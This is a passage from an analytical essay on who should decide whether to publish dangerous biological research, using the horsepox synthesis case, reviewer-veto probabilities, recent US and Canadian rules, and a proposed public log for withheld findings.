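*Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) asks whether recreating the horsepox virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lewis, quoted by Lentzos, imagines 100 scientists who each decide in good faith whether to recreate the virus. The virus stays extinct only if all 100 decide against it.

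The case may not fit, because Evans did not act entirely alone. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Case Study*, report that he contacted Canadian regulators for approval and told a World Health Organization committee, of which he was a member, about the result. A committee at the publisher PLOS reviewed the paper and concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. However, the virus already existed when the WHO committee heard about it.

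Also, the curse concerns people who act for the common good, but Tonix had a commercial interest. Berger and colleagues note that a new smallpox vaccine could make the company eligible for a voucher, which it could use or sell, for faster federal review of a drug. Asking people to allow for their own errors does little to address a conflict of interest.

Experts also disagree about whether publication was a mistake. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that it made smallpox technically easier to produce and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* concluded that the paper would mainly help highly experienced people, who would still need extra time and money. If that added risk was small enough, the decision to publish may have been correct. It is also unclear how many other teams could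 have done the work and chose not to, so nobody can say whether N was 100 or three.

The unilateralist's curse may apply more to the journals than to the laboratory. An author can keep submitting a paper until one journal accepts it. If five journals each have an independent 20 per cent chance of accepting a paper that all of them should refuse, the chance that at least one accepts it is 67 per cent. Two journals rejected the horsepox paper, possibly for reasons unrelated to security, but they could not have stopped another journal from publishing it.

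Public criticism was not a reliable check either. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had made another relative of the smallpox virus, and Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

### When every reviewer has a veto

The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block publication. Suppose 25 reviewers each hold a veto, and each wrongly objects to a harmless paper 5 per cent of the time. The chance that all of them approve is again 28 per cent, so they block about 72 per cent of harmless papers. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the same problem in reverse. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

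At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans described authors cutting material until every reviewer is satisfied, which gives each reviewer something close to a veto. The experts who reviewed his company's report with Microsoft disagreed widely, and their opinions tended to reflect their tolerance for risk, so the most cautious had the most influence.

Nick Sofroniew's company, EvolutionaryScale, had an easier time with its protein model. It gave outside experts set criteria, such as whether the model lowered barriers to misuse and whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks, and told them to focus on concrete, immediate dangers. The experts agreed fairly readily. Shared criteria can prevent disagreements about what the question is, but they can also lead every reviewer to miss the same thing.

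How many objections it takes to block a paper matters a great deal. Suppose that five reviewers each wrongly object to 5 per cent of harmless papers and miss the danger in 40 per cent of hazardous ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Objections needed to block a paper | Harmless papers blocked | Hazardous papers let through |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| Two | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| Three | 0.1% | 31.7% |

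If ten papers in 1,000 are hazardous, requiring two objections instead of one to block publication would let through about 200 more harmless papers and, on average, 0.8 more hazardous ones. That would be a good trade for moderate hazards, but perhaps a terrible one if any of the ten could contribute to a global catastrophe. A panel could reserve the one-objection rule for the narrow tier of most dangerous work.

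Lentzos would go further and require funders, scientists and publishers to prove that their work is not dangerous. This would guard well against the curse. But hardly anyone can prove that a finding will never help an attacker, so one determined sceptic could block almost anything.

### Authors, institutions, funders, journals and governments

Each possible decision-maker knows different things and has different reasons to say yes or no.

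| Who decides | What they know best | What they stand to gain | When they can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The work and its details | Credit, promotion, sometimes money | At any stage |
| Institution | Its staff and laboratories | Grants and prestige, or avoiding a scandal | Before and during the work |
| Funder | The plan and its alternatives | Useful results, or profit for a company | Before the work starts |
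| Journal | The finished paper | Important papers and readers | After the work is done |
| Government | Intelligence about attackers | Security, or avoiding blame | At any stage, but often slowly |

Authors have strong reasons to publish. Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers, and that funders increasingly require researchers to make their data public. But authors can also gain from secrecy. After other laboratories contradicted the claims about the botulinum toxin, the geneticist Paul Keim wrote that it was unethical to hinder competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons.

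Funders can prevent a hazard from arising. In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched the Bio Funders Compact, whose members agree to consider safety and security before funding research. Jamie Yassif, who described it at the National Academies workshop, said such reviews can catch risks early, especially outside the United States. But funders cannot review in advance a result that researchers don't expect, such as the Australian mousepox team's.

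Governments can consult secret intelligence about who might misuse a finding, as the American biosecurity board did during the H5N1 dispute. They may still need outside specialists to explain what the finding would let those people do.

A sensible arrangement would therefore use more than one of these decision-makers. The funder and the institution could review the plan, and a small panel with members from outside the project could review any result more dangerous than expected. The author would supply the facts but would not decide alone.

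### Releases that no journal sees

Journals have less control than they once did. Anthony Gitter explained at the workshop that a preprint server, which posts papers before peer review, releases a manuscript immediately after screening it. Authors can post the data, code or model at any point, on almost any website. If a journal later asks them to remove a detail, readers may already have copied it.

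The horsepox news also came out before the paper. Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and *Science* brought it wider attention that July, six months before PLOS One published the study. By then the journal could still withhold the method, but the news that somebody had recreated the virus was already public. Esvelt (2018) adds in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that the press coverage spelled out the implications for anyone who had missed them.

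When an author can post work without anyone else's approval, only rules that apply before posting can prevent a mistake. Funders could make a security review a condition of the grant, and universities could require one before anything is released publicly, including software. According to the National Academies, many workshop participants also wanted biosecurity training throughout scientific careers, since a researcher who understands the risk may be less likely to look for another outlet when one refuses to publish.

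### American rules since 2024

In May 2024 the United States issued a policy on research likely to yield knowledge that someone could misuse to do serious harm with little or no modification. The policy also covered work on pathogens that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause significant illness. President Trump's Executive Order 14292 rescinded the policy on 5 May 2025 and gave officials 120 days to review and replace it.

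The replacement policy took more than 14 months. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health worked from interim notices, including one on ending or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function" research, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The White House science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, and the government scheduled it to take effect in mid-November.

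The new policy changes who decides. The government has already ruled out the seven banned categories, and no funding agency can make an exception for a project on its merits. Researchers and universities must identify work that could cause serious harm and assess its risks and benefits before they apply for money, 虎嗅网 reports. A new federal board will take over from funding agencies the review of proposals that may fall into a banned category. The board then makes a recommendation to the agency, CIDRAP reports.

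Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years. This gives universities a strong reason to stop borderline projects, because they could lose years of funding if they wrongly approve a study but only the study itself if they wrongly reject it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University and one of Lewis's co-authors, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

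The policy also leaves large gaps. It bans federal money for reviving extinct pathogens, so it might well have stopped a federally funded horsepox experiment. But it does not yet cover private money, which paid for the actual experiment. A working group will consider further rules, and the government would need Congress to pass a law. The policy is also less strict about work done on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor biological research that uses AI, but that funding for it is not banned.

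The policy acts mainly through funding for experiments, so a scientist who already has a dangerous result, from permitted or private work, still has to decide with colleagues and editors what to publish.

### Canada's licences and the gap in international law

Canada regulates laboratories rather than research grants. According to Berger and colleagues, a law that came fully into force in December 2015 requires a licence for any facility that works with human pathogens above the lowest risk group. People with access to the most dangerous pathogens need a security clearance. Research facilities must also submit a plan for finding and reducing the risks of dual-use work, and federal officials check that they follow it.

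A laboratory cannot escape these rules by finding a private sponsor, as it can under the American system. But the institution still assesses its own research. The University of Alberta submitted such a plan, and the horsepox project went ahead.

No international body makes these decisions for everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of biological weapons but barely addresses research. Lentzos explains that its negotiators deliberately avoided the question because they could not easily separate harmful studies from useful ones. Countries therefore face the unilateralist's curse too. If each sets its own rules, the country that has the most favorable view of an experiment is the most likely to allow it, and everyone can read the results.

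### A public record of secret decisions

People who cannot see a restricted finding cannot judge whether it is dangerous enough to hide, and explaining the danger fully might give the finding away. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a mistaken or self-serving restriction from a justified one. In the toxin case, nobody could test the reason for secrecy until other laboratories received the bacterium. For this reason, Atanda and colleagues want an independent group to check RAND's decisions. They also criticise earlier federal reviews as slow and opaque.

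*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure that would let outsiders check how a decision was made without seeing the withheld information. The procedure is meant for AI safety research, but most of it could apply to biology. A committee would meet whenever researchers wanted to withhold information. It would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert, though companies could sometimes use their own safety team in place of the expert.

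The committee would record who might misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether a milder measure would work. It would also choose a level of disclosure and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. If any of these were missing, the committee would have a reason to refuse the restriction.

A public log would then list the restriction, the basic reason for it, the kinds of material withheld and the review date. The committee's members would sign the entry by name. Anyone could object that the restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough or that the review date had passed. A second committee, with at least half its members new, would then examine the case.

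Outsiders would still have to trust the committee about the danger, but they could see whether the same company always approved its own secrets, or whether a restriction had outlived its review date. In the toxin case, a log with a date might have led other laboratories to get involved sooner.

Navaie does not specify how the committee should vote. If each of three members independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly wanting to restrict harmless material, a committee that decides by majority would restrict it 0.7 per cent of the time, and one that lets any single member impose a restriction would do so 14 per cent of the time.

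The log could also be an attention hazard. If an entry showed that a laboratory had withheld a method for a particular virus, an attacker would know where to look, much as the missing fission papers alerted Soviet physicists. For the most dangerous findings, the public entry could give only a broad category and a review date, while an independent inspector kept the full record.

A larger gap is that the committee meets only when someone wants to withhold material. A researcher who wrongly believes a finding is safe can publish it without consulting anyone, which is how the unilateralist's curse causes harm. To guard against this too, funders or universities would have to send the committee any plans to publish potentially catastrophic findings.
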